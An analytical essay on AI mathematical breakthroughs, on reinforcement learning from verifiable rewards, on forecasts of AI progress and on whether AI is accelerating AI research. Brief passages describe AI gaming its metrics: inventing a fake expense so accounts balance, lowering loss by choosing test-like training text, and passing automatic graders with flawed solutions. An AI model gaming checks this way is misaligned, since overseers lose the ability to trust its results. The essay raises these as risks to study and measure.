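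In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the best arrangement of *n* points on a plane has only slightly more than *n* pairs exactly one unit apart (Kucharski, *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*). The model found arrangements with far more. The mathematician Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended the paper presenting the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

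On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described that solution as connecting known concepts. Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos under the name 3Blue1Brown, saw the same pattern in another Erdős problem, number 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers. The solution borrowed a type of random process from probability theory, and experts would have known how to proceed once someone suggested it. Connecting known concepts in this way is combinational creativity, and a system that has read every field has an obvious advantage at it.

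OpenAI announced ten more results in August, including the first "non-sofic" group, which group theorists had wanted to find for years. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, noticed that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved by then were settled by counterexamples. One might conclude that AI is good at searching for objects and bad at arguments.

Gowers thinks the distinction between finding a counterexample and proving a positive statement is hard to draw. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, he found a number *N* with no exceptions above it, which is a counterexample to the claim that every number has a larger exception. But all the difficulty was in proving that *N* has this property. AI had also proved difficult positive statements.

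The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A famous question is whether a smooth flow can break down, with a quantity such as its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved this can happen in three dimensions when an outside force acts on the fluid. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, counts the problem among the biggest in mathematics.

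Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had announced a similar breakdown the day before for the Euler equations, which ignore the fluid's internal friction. Buckmaster gave considerable credit to earlier ideas by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and made serious allegations of misconduct against OpenAI. Because the two results came so close together and their history is disputed, the Navier–Stokes proof is better evidence that AI can complete a very hard construction than that it can think of one unaided.

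In August, Gowers reasoned that if AI were better than people at every aspect of mathematics, its speed would already have produced a flood of results. The flood came on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Checking remained a weak point. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error.

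In *Mathematics and AI*, the computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg (2026) reports that the same method solved problems on which Goldberg had failed, each with a single prompt. The prompts are instructions to solve a problem, perhaps building on certain earlier results, to keep trying, and to produce a proof that a computer can check. Goldberg calls the model's absorption of all past mathematics a key ingredient. This supports the claim about data, although a prompt that names useful earlier results also supplies part of the idea.

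In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Sanderson had earlier described three forms a proof might take. It might connect distant fields, perhaps building on a resemblance that the number theorist Hugh Montgomery and the physicist Freeman Dyson noticed between the hypothesis and the energy levels of atomic nuclei. It might require an entirely new theory, or it might just be very long. Knowing that the proof is correct doesn't show whether it contains a new theory. Mathematicians will find out by trying its ideas on other problems, which they have had only a few weeks to do.

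On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the five-page argument. The mathematicians Per Enflo and Charles Read had built such counterexamples on other kinds of space decades earlier, so the goal was clear. The proof is too short for endurance to explain the model's success. The model found a construction that specialists had missed, and proof checkers confirmed it.

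These results refute the prediction that problems needing a new idea would stay unsolved however good the checker was. Gowers led a group that tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) admits that language models succeeded without any insights from that kind of study. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues more broadly, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), that enough computing power can solve problems that seemed to require exceptional ingenuity.

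But people posed every one of these problems. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) quotes a forecast by Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences that human experts will remain essential for identifying promising questions and providing key ideas. The 2026 results count more against the part about key ideas than the part about questions. A working mathematician's experience also suggests that proof is only part of the job. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026) estimates a productivity gain of about 50%, even though AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours, because it is still bad at some of the other steps.

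### Does training add abilities or only make them more reliable?

If a model starts with zero probability of producing a new idea, it will not find that idea in any number of attempts, and reinforcement learning will have no success to reinforce. Researchers have compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to test whether it can overcome this limit.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. With large *k*, this includes problems the model solves only occasionally as well as those it solves reliably.

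Training can raise a model's score with one attempt while lowering its score with many. Suppose a base model solves each problem in a set on 2% of attempts. After training, it solves half of the problems on 90% of attempts and never solves the rest. Its score with one attempt rises from 2% to 45%, but the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had tens or hundreds. With up to 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, the trained model solved none that the base model missed, and it failed on four (13.3%) that the base model solved. They concluded that RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. Training on a stronger model's answers did add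 new abilities.

Some of the correct AIME answers may be lucky guesses. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. But the team read some of the solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning, and guessing cannot explain the programming results, because those solutions have to pass tests.

*ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, reached a different conclusion with longer and more varied training. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles. Its average score with one attempt rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the original model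 was already strong, the score with many attempts stagnated or fell after training, as Yue and colleagues would predict.

The two findings are compatible if the result depends on what pretraining already covered. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested this with artificial data, so the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen. When the model was scored on 128 attempts per problem, reinforcement learning raised scores only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice tasks were at the edge of the model's ability.

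*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on families of programming problems that it could not initially solve, even with many attempts. Training first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later required a full solution. After a long period with almost no full solutions, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Partial credit rewards the early steps, which is the difference between the two columns of the search table.

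Work from 2026 suggests that some apparent limits are due to how researchers train models. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* found that hard questions seldom affect the model, so rare feedback may look like a lack of ability in a short run. But the restarts that Zhu and colleagues used on software tasks barely raised the model's best score, so they seem more likely to have sped up learning than to have added a new ability.

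RLVR can therefore teach a model to do things it never did before, at least when the model already has the component skills and can get some reward during training. None of these experiments required a concept that people didn't already have.

### Concepts whose worth takes decades to show

Group theory is the standard example of slow feedback. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sanderson traces it back to Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who studied how an expression changes when you swap its variables. That work did not solve anything at the time. About 50 years later, Galois built on it in the unclear, incomplete papers that the academy rejected. Another 20 years passed before Joseph Liouville saw value in them, and about 20 more before Camille Jordan wrote something like a modern treatment. In the twentieth century, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann used groups to predict quarks.

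A verifier that rewarded solved problems would have given Lagrange no reward for his question, and expert referees were little better at judging Galois's work. Sanderson suggests rewarding compression instead, measured by how few concepts are needed to explain the known facts.

The history of astronomy supports this idea but also shows its limits. Tao notes that Copernicus's sun-centred system was much simpler than Ptolemy's but also much less accurate until Kepler improved it. Until then, rewarding simplicity rather than accuracy would have favoured the right theory. But Johann Bode's simple formula for the planets' distances from the sun correctly predicted the positions of Uranus and the asteroid Ceres, then failed badly for Neptune. The earlier matches were a coincidence, yet a reward for compression would have favoured the formula for decades.

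Tao argues that an idea's value depends partly on what people do with it later. Base ten is useful largely because everyone uses it, and another network design might have become standard if it had arrived before the transformer. Tao therefore thinks that judging ideas may never suit reinforcement learning the way more local problems do. As AI makes ideas almost effortless to produce, Tao expects the bottleneck to become deciding which ones are worth pursuing.

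People could produce some of the missing feedback deliberately. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", as mathematicians now do for proofs. Giving this credit would also create a record of expert judgments that a model could learn from, though those judgments could be wrong for the same reasons that Galois's referees were. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that explanations also have practical value, because people who lack understanding cannot work out what they need to ask.

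### Could any result refute the feedback explanation?

Researchers can test whether feedback explains AI's successes and failures only if they rate the feedback in a field before they see how well AI does there. Otherwise, they could credit every success to good feedback and blame every failure on slow feedback, and no evidence could contradict them. For example, they could measure how long experts take to agree on an idea, how often those experts later change their minds, and how many ideas the experts can judge in a year.

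Slow feedback seems to hold back people as well as machines, which suggests that it is more than an excuse. Patel points out that Darwin published natural selection in 1859, long after Newton published the laws of motion in 1687, although Darwin's idea seems simpler. Newton could test his equations against the moon's orbit, while the evidence for natural selection had to accumulate. Tao adds that communication mattered too. Ord's geometry examples suggest that feedback alone is not enough, since those ideas took two thousand years to appear even though people could check proofs all along.

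The phrase "slow feedback" is also misleading if Tao is right that an idea's value depends partly on later choices, because even a faster verifier could not determine that value before people make those choices.

One experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Large libraries of formal proofs contain definitions that make thousands of later proofs shorter. Researchers could remove some of these definitions, expand the proofs that used them, and ask a model to propose replacements. A program could score each proposal by how much it shortened proofs that the model had not seen, with a penalty for mere abbreviations. The score would be fast, objective and graded, and the library would supply plenty of data. The areas of the library used for testing would have to be newer than the model, so that it couldn't recall the missing definitions.

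Suppose the model had some early successes but, after millions of practice attempts, was no better at finding definitions in new areas, while experts given the same material did well. The claim that feedback and data are the main limits would then fail in a case that meets its conditions. If the model instead improved steadily, the argument that hard problems need insight would be much weaker, but only for concepts that prove useful within an existing body of work.

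The opposite result would also count against the feedback explanation. If models trained almost entirely on checkable problems began to pose questions that mathematicians found as fruitful as their own, and improved at this as fast as they had at proofs, poor feedback would not have been holding them back. Ord wrote in August that there was very little evidence either way. The mathematician M. Levent Doğan, in the second response published by Proofs and Prompts, asks why anyone should assume that AI will excel at proofs and nothing more. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, gives a reason not to treat the present gap as permanent, since three years earlier AI systems could not reliably add two numbers.

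## How well does the argument forecast progress, and does it extend to AI research?

Known results are easy to explain, so correct predictions made in advance are stronger evidence for the feedback argument. Few of its supporters gave dates or probabilities. Other forecasters did, and their record shows how hard AI progress has been to predict.

### The forecast record

In August 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt published forecasts he had commissioned for MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about half by 2025. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% in June 2022, three years earlier than forecast.

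In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave 8.6%, and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. This miss alone proves little, because events with a probability of 8.6% do happen, but forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and their errors have mostly been in that direction. Naam (2026) concedes this in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, despite arguing against expecting runaway progress.

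Considering feedback would have helped forecasters more with the Olympiad than with MATH. MATH has an answer key, but Minerva was not trained by checking its answers against it. Google took a general language model and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Minerva scored 50.3% when the most common of many answers was used, while a single answer was right 33.6% of the time. So the progress that surprised forecasters in 2022 came from data and scale. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems came later and contributed to the gold medals.

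At least one researcher did forecast progress early by reasoning from feedback. Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* quotes a 2019 paper in which Christian Szegedy argued that automatically translating mathematics into formal language was a promising path to general mathematical reasoning. DeepMind's AlphaProof followed that path in 2024. The systems that won gold a year later reasoned in ordinary language, so Szegedy was right to expect progress in mathematics but only partly right about how it would happen.

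In spring 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, asked where beyond mathematics and programming a computer can grade answers to hard problems, and how much training on such problems will improve models at everything else. She thought rapid progress could continue only if at least one of the answers was favourable. Her best guess was that automatic grading would spread to a small share of useful work, and that models would then need only small, hand-made datasets to become excellent at much more.

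Toner left open whether one such dataset would cover a whole job, such as being a personal assistant, or only a task like booking a flight. The training environments on the market look closer to the single-task case. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, cites the company Mechanize, where one engineer spends about a week building an environment around a single failure seen in a leading model.

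The table gives scores for several forecasts by people who reasoned at least partly from feedback. The Educating Silicon essay on where the world is rich in feedback dates from the turn of 2025. Toner quotes the forecasts by Nathan Lambert and by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Educating Silicon | AI will keep improving fastest where feedback is quick and cheap | Right for mathematics and programming |
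| Educating Silicon, reporting a common view | Models will largely solve FrontierMath within a few years | Right, including a harder tier that Epoch AI added later |
| Educating Silicon | Models from different companies will move apart as their training data diverges | Little sign of it in overall ability, since followers catch up quickly |
| Lambert, 2025 | Reasoning models will be superhuman at checkable tasks within three years | Right for many open problems in mathematics |
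| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Models will judge subjective work well enough to train on their own verdicts | Not yet shown |
| Wei, 2025 | AI will solve every solvable problem with all five properties within a few years | Not yet due |

These forecasters did well at predicting which fields would advance, but much worse at predicting how and when. Educating Silicon first said that OpenAI's success in mathematics depended on scoring each step of a solution, then withdrew this a few weeks later, when DeepSeek showed that scoring final answers was enough. People who understood verifiers well have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of progress. The argument that more reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025 proved too optimistic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt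 expected AI to speed up AI progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, far below METR's later estimate for Anthropic.

The comparison with the forecasters of 2021 and 2022 is also unfair to them. By late 2024, OpenAI's o1 had already shown large gains in mathematics and code and almost none in writing. Anyone who expected that pattern to continue would have scored as well as someone with a theory of feedback. And the superforecasters' 2.3% can receive a bad score, unlike a forecast with no probability.

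Video games could still provide a clean test of Wei's prediction. Many have an objective score that is instant, exact and graded, developers can run thousands of copies at once, and people have already beaten them. Famous open conjectures are a worse test because nobody can be sure they are solvable, and they lack the fifth property because a proof checker gives no partial credit for a proof that almost works. Educating Silicon placed games among the fields where feedback is fastest and easiest to get, yet language models scored close to zero at the game NetHack when the essay appeared. In November 2026 Patel still listed quick mastery of an unfamiliar video game among the main things that set people apart from AI. If developers put real effort into such games and models still can't beat them by mid-2028, Wei's prediction will have failed on problems known to be solvable.

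### From feedback and data to a forecast

A forecast should start with how people would check the work, not with whether the task has a single right answer. Toner's example is writing a poem that must satisfy a list of constraints. The task has no single right answer, but a program can check most of the constraints at once.

The numbers in this bookkeeping example are invented but plausible. Suppose a model has to produce a firm's monthly accounts from its invoices and bank statements, and currently gets 10% of months entirely right.

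1. **Feedback.** One check is whether the accounts agree with the bank balance. It takes a moment, but suppose it accepts 30% of wrong accounts. With a 10% pass rate, 73% of the accepted accounts would then be wrong. The model could also learn to make any accounts balance by inventing a "miscellaneous" expense. A better check compares the result with accounts that an accountant has already finished. If it accepts 90% of correct accounts and 2% of wrong ones, about one accepted set in six is wrong.
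2. **Difficulty.** With a 10% pass rate, a group of 16 attempts has an 81% chance of containing both a success and a failure, so most groups would teach the model something.
3. **Data.** The better check needs finished accounts. A developer who could buy 20,000 months of them would have slightly more tasks than the 17,000 questions in DAPO. But if they all came from shops, they would teach little about accounts for construction firms.
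4. **Rate of improvement.** A small training run shows how quickly practice helps. Say that each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the odds of success by nine.

To get 90% of months right, the odds must rise from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase. That takes two tenfold increases in compute, or 100 times the compute of the small run.

This gives the amount of compute needed, but the date depends on how fast developers increase the compute they devote to bookkeeping. The model reaches the target in two years if that compute grows tenfold each year, 3.3 years if it grows fourfold, and 6.6 years if it doubles. If developers have no interest in bookkeeping, the model may never reach the target by this route.

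The estimate also assumes that the odds keep rising at the same rate, although gains from reinforcement learning can level off well below 90%. It leaves out skills that carry over from other training, which could bring the result sooner, and learning methods that nobody has invented yet. The method is most useful for ranking fields and for identifying what would change the forecast, which here would be access to finished accounts from many kinds of firm.

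### Is AI research a checkable field?

Dwarkesh Patel applied the same reasoning to AI research in November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

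This forecast takes mathematics as its model. AI now solves problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but critics object that it still can't ask deep questions or found new fields. Patel replies that this limitation matters much less in AI research, because AI companies want a recipe that trains better models and will use one that works even if nobody can explain it. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, and a proof is often just a way to do that.

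Patel's example is the transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented two years earlier. Before 2017, many researchers had noticed that attention, a way for a network to relate distant parts of a text, would make training easier to run in parallel. Somebody still had to put the pieces together and persist until it worked. Current models do well at mathematics problems that similarly require combining known ideas from several fields.

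Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hard part, which is defining a metric before a model can improve it. She thinks that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can pursue without gaming them, and that this work requires its own data and environments.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that AI research already has such metrics, including a model's loss on unseen text. Others would work for any kind of AI, such as how fast it masters a new video game, how many open mathematics problems it solves, or how quickly a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel adds that a real improvement in learning shows up on many measures at once. For example, researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it also turned out to be good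 at generating images.

Patel argues that the people who improved training text needed no expertise outside machine learning. In the study with Han, most of the improvement came from better filtering and better synthetic text. An AI that is good at machine learning could do that work too.

Loss on unseen text is the strongest item on Patel's list, because the text itself supplies the correct answers. But the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the finished models became far more capable. An automated researcher that judged models only by loss would have missed most of that progress. It could also lower the loss by choosing training text that resembles the test text, which is the kind of gaming Wu has in mind.

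Automation makes flawed metrics more dangerous, because many agents can test far more ideas than people can. Suppose researchers try ten changes that do nothing, each on a fresh training run, and measure the results with a standard error of 2.2 points. The best of them will seem to gain about 3.4 points. If agents try 10,000 useless changes, the best will seem to gain about 8.5 points. Retesting the best-scoring changes on new tasks corrects this error, but it doesn't help if the benchmark measures the wrong thing.

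Feedback in AI research can also be slow. A small experiment may finish within hours, but the method that performs best at small scale can fall behind at large scale, and a full-sized training run takes much longer. Extrapolating from the first part of a run, as Khatri and colleagues did, shortens the wait but doesn't remove it. In formal proof, by contrast, a quick check gives the final result.

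Still, human researchers got from GPT-3 to GPT-6 using these same imperfect metrics. Patel's forecast can hold even if the metrics can be gamed, as long as they are good enough for agents to repeat that sort of progress much faster and somebody notices when a gain is false. Wu's objection is a good reason to expect wasted effort and some false gains, but a weaker reason to expect the whole process to fail.

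### Will real-world data set the pace?

Reed grants that AI may automate AI research but denies that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. He argued in May 2026 that models become good at what they practise, and that AI companies lack the material models need to practise most things.

For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the work itself. Code is an exception because the text is the product. Reed notes that there is no equivalent of GitHub for closing an investment round or negotiating with an armed group, and compares training on what people write about such tasks to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A more sample-efficient learner would not help where there is no relevant data.

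Reed argues that simulation would not fill the gap either, because a model confined to a data centre can't check whether its simulated customers or voters behave like real ones. People reveal their preferences only when they choose, so some of the data does not exist until somebody offers them a product. Reed also cites evidence that maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. An isolated AI could raise such scores indefinitely without becoming more useful. This is the "Goodhart singularity" of the title, a reference to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

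Forethought agrees that AI will need real-world data but disagrees about how long it takes to collect. It expects automated researchers to find learning methods that need no more examples than people do. Learning methods transfer well between tasks, even when the networks trained with them transfer poorly. AlphaZero used the same method to master chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Developers could build methods on some digital tasks, test them on very different ones, and keep those that transfer.

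Forethought then imagines 1,000 people in each job who record their screens and wear cameras. In four months, each group would produce more than 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share their data, but an AI company could pay them well or promise to use the resulting model only for them. Forethought guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the rapid progress in AI research.

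That may be right for jobs whose results appear within days. But 300 years of recordings collected in four months contain no example of a five-year project from start to finish. Recording more people would add examples of the early stages but not of the outcome. For drug trials, long construction projects or careers in politics, Reed's argument still holds even if learning becomes far more efficient, unless older records are detailed enough to replace the recordings.

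Reed's argument is weakest for AI research. Reed makes an exception for coding because AI companies are their own customers there, a point Forethought also relies on. When a model fails at a research task, the company can study the failure, write demonstrations and tests, and try again without waiting for anyone outside it.

### Forethought's case for delay without a stop

Forethought's September 2026 analysis is about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster inside a data centre while the supply of chips grows slowly. It measures time from the point when a company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Forethought expects data to cause two main delays after that point.

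One comes from what it calls the human-quality ceiling. So far, developers have improved data mainly by extracting what people already know. They filter out bad text, pay experts for demonstrations and build environments from software that people wrote. OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples. Once AI surpasses the experts, these methods no longer produce better data, and the AI has to construct it, for instance by thinking at length about each demonstration or by setting problems that are easier to check than to solve.

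The other delay is a "paradigm tax". Models learned about transformers from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use them, as well as from the original paper. If AI invents a replacement, only a few write-ups of it will exist at first, too few for a model that needs many examples. An AI could therefore fall behind human researchers in using the methods it invents, even if it matches them on existing ones. To make up for this, it could write its own large and varied collection of examples, which takes computing power, or learn how to learn from fewer.

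Forethought expects these delays to slow the explosion but not to stop it from accelerating, and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. It reasons that the delays lengthen every step by the same proportion. If each step would have been shorter than the one before, that remains true when every step takes 50% longer.

The conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. Let step *k* take

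*T*ₖ = *T*₁ × *h* × (*s* × *g*)^(*k*−1)

- *T*₁ is the length of the first step without any handicap.
- *h* is the handicap at the first step, so 1.5 means 50% longer.
- *s* is the length of each step relative to the one before, without any handicap.
- *g* is the factor by which the handicap grows from one step to the next.

Progress accelerates only if *s* × *g* is less than 1. Forethought's assumption is that *g* equals 1, in which case *h* drops out of the condition. The table starts with a 12-month step and sets *s* at 0.8:

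| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 5 | All five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 7.7 | 4.9 | 40 |
| 50% at every step | 18 months | 11.5 | 7.4 | 60 |
| 50%, then growing by a tenth per step | 18 months | 13.9 | 10.8 | 71 |
| 50%, then growing by 30% per step | 18 months | 19.5 | 21.1 | 98 |

In the last row, steps become longer and there is no explosion. The threshold also depends on how fast progress would accelerate without the handicap. To cancel the acceleration, the handicap must grow by 25% per step when *s* is 0.8, but only by a little over 5% when *s* is 0.95.

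There is reason to expect growth, at least for a while, because the first method to replace the transformer will probably resemble it, and much of what people have written about transformers will still apply. But the third or fourth replacement may have little in common with anything people have written about. Mistakes may also get harder to catch as AI's abilities move further beyond those of the people checking its work.

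Other changes would shrink the handicap. Forethought points out that once AI can learn well from few examples, the paradigm tax will no longer apply. It adds that data in many areas has already come close to the human ceiling. If progress in those areas has not slowed, the ceiling matters less than it seems.

So the handicap probably rises and then falls, even on Forethought's own account, and treating it as "the same at every stage" is a simplification. Acceleration would survive a temporary rise if *s* is low enough, but Naam doubts that it is. He calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which in this formula means that *s* is above 1 even without a handicap.

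Forethought is less confident about the stage before the explosion, because there are few records of how good researchers choose experiments. If reinforcement learning continues to transfer poorly to new tasks, developers may have to build environments for most parts of the job, which could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Forethought also accepts that the explosion could be blocked if some algorithms work only at large scale, though it considers this a shortage of compute rather than data.

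### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR published the most detailed outside study of this question on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

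The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this drop may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

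METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

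Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

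Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more:

1. Progress comes from better methods as well as from more training compute. If each had supplied half of it, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
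2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If they matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(*L* × *K*), where *L* is labour and *K* is compute for experiments. With *K* unchanged, *L* must then rise by a factor of four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To allow for this, Cotra settles on about ten.

Anthropic staff informally estimate a speed-up of about 12, which is close. But the square root in the second step is an assumption, and a different balance between labour and experiments would give a very different answer. If the estimate is roughly right, even a tenfold increase in researchers' work only doubles progress while compute for experiments stays limited.

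The feedback argument would predict the doubling, since the doubling concerns well-specified tasks. It does not show that AI has begun to improve twice as fast at work that is hard to check. It also doesn't settle the dispute between Patel and Wu, because an index built from benchmarks would rise even if the gains existed only on benchmarks. Patel cites two other figures that are even weaker evidence, because they measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster their models improve. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 a day of AI coding work to over $7,000 during the summer, and Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

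Google DeepMind reported a different result in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It said that AI was automating some parts of the work but that people remained involved. In an interview reported on 29 November in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

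These statements don't have to conflict. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could do a large share of the work and still only keep progress at its old pace. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing a change in the weeks after the report, or using a broader definition of self-improvement, since the article counts any AI help with designing, training or debugging later models. Google may also be behind Anthropic in using AI for research. The two companies' findings would be easier to compare if both measured acceleration the same way.

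In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed two people who make very different forecasts from this evidence. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10–20% chance that AI will set off a software-only explosion within three years, with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed outside data. He thinks the evidence is too weak to justify more confidence that such an explosion would continue through many successive tenfold improvements. His median date for full automation is 2040.

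Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of an explosion above 50% and thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects weaknesses such as the need for so much data to disappear soon afterwards. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If Erdil's predictions come true by the end of 2027 but AI research still requires people, that will be only modest evidence for his forecast, because Kokotajlo also allows for full automation in 2028 or 2029.
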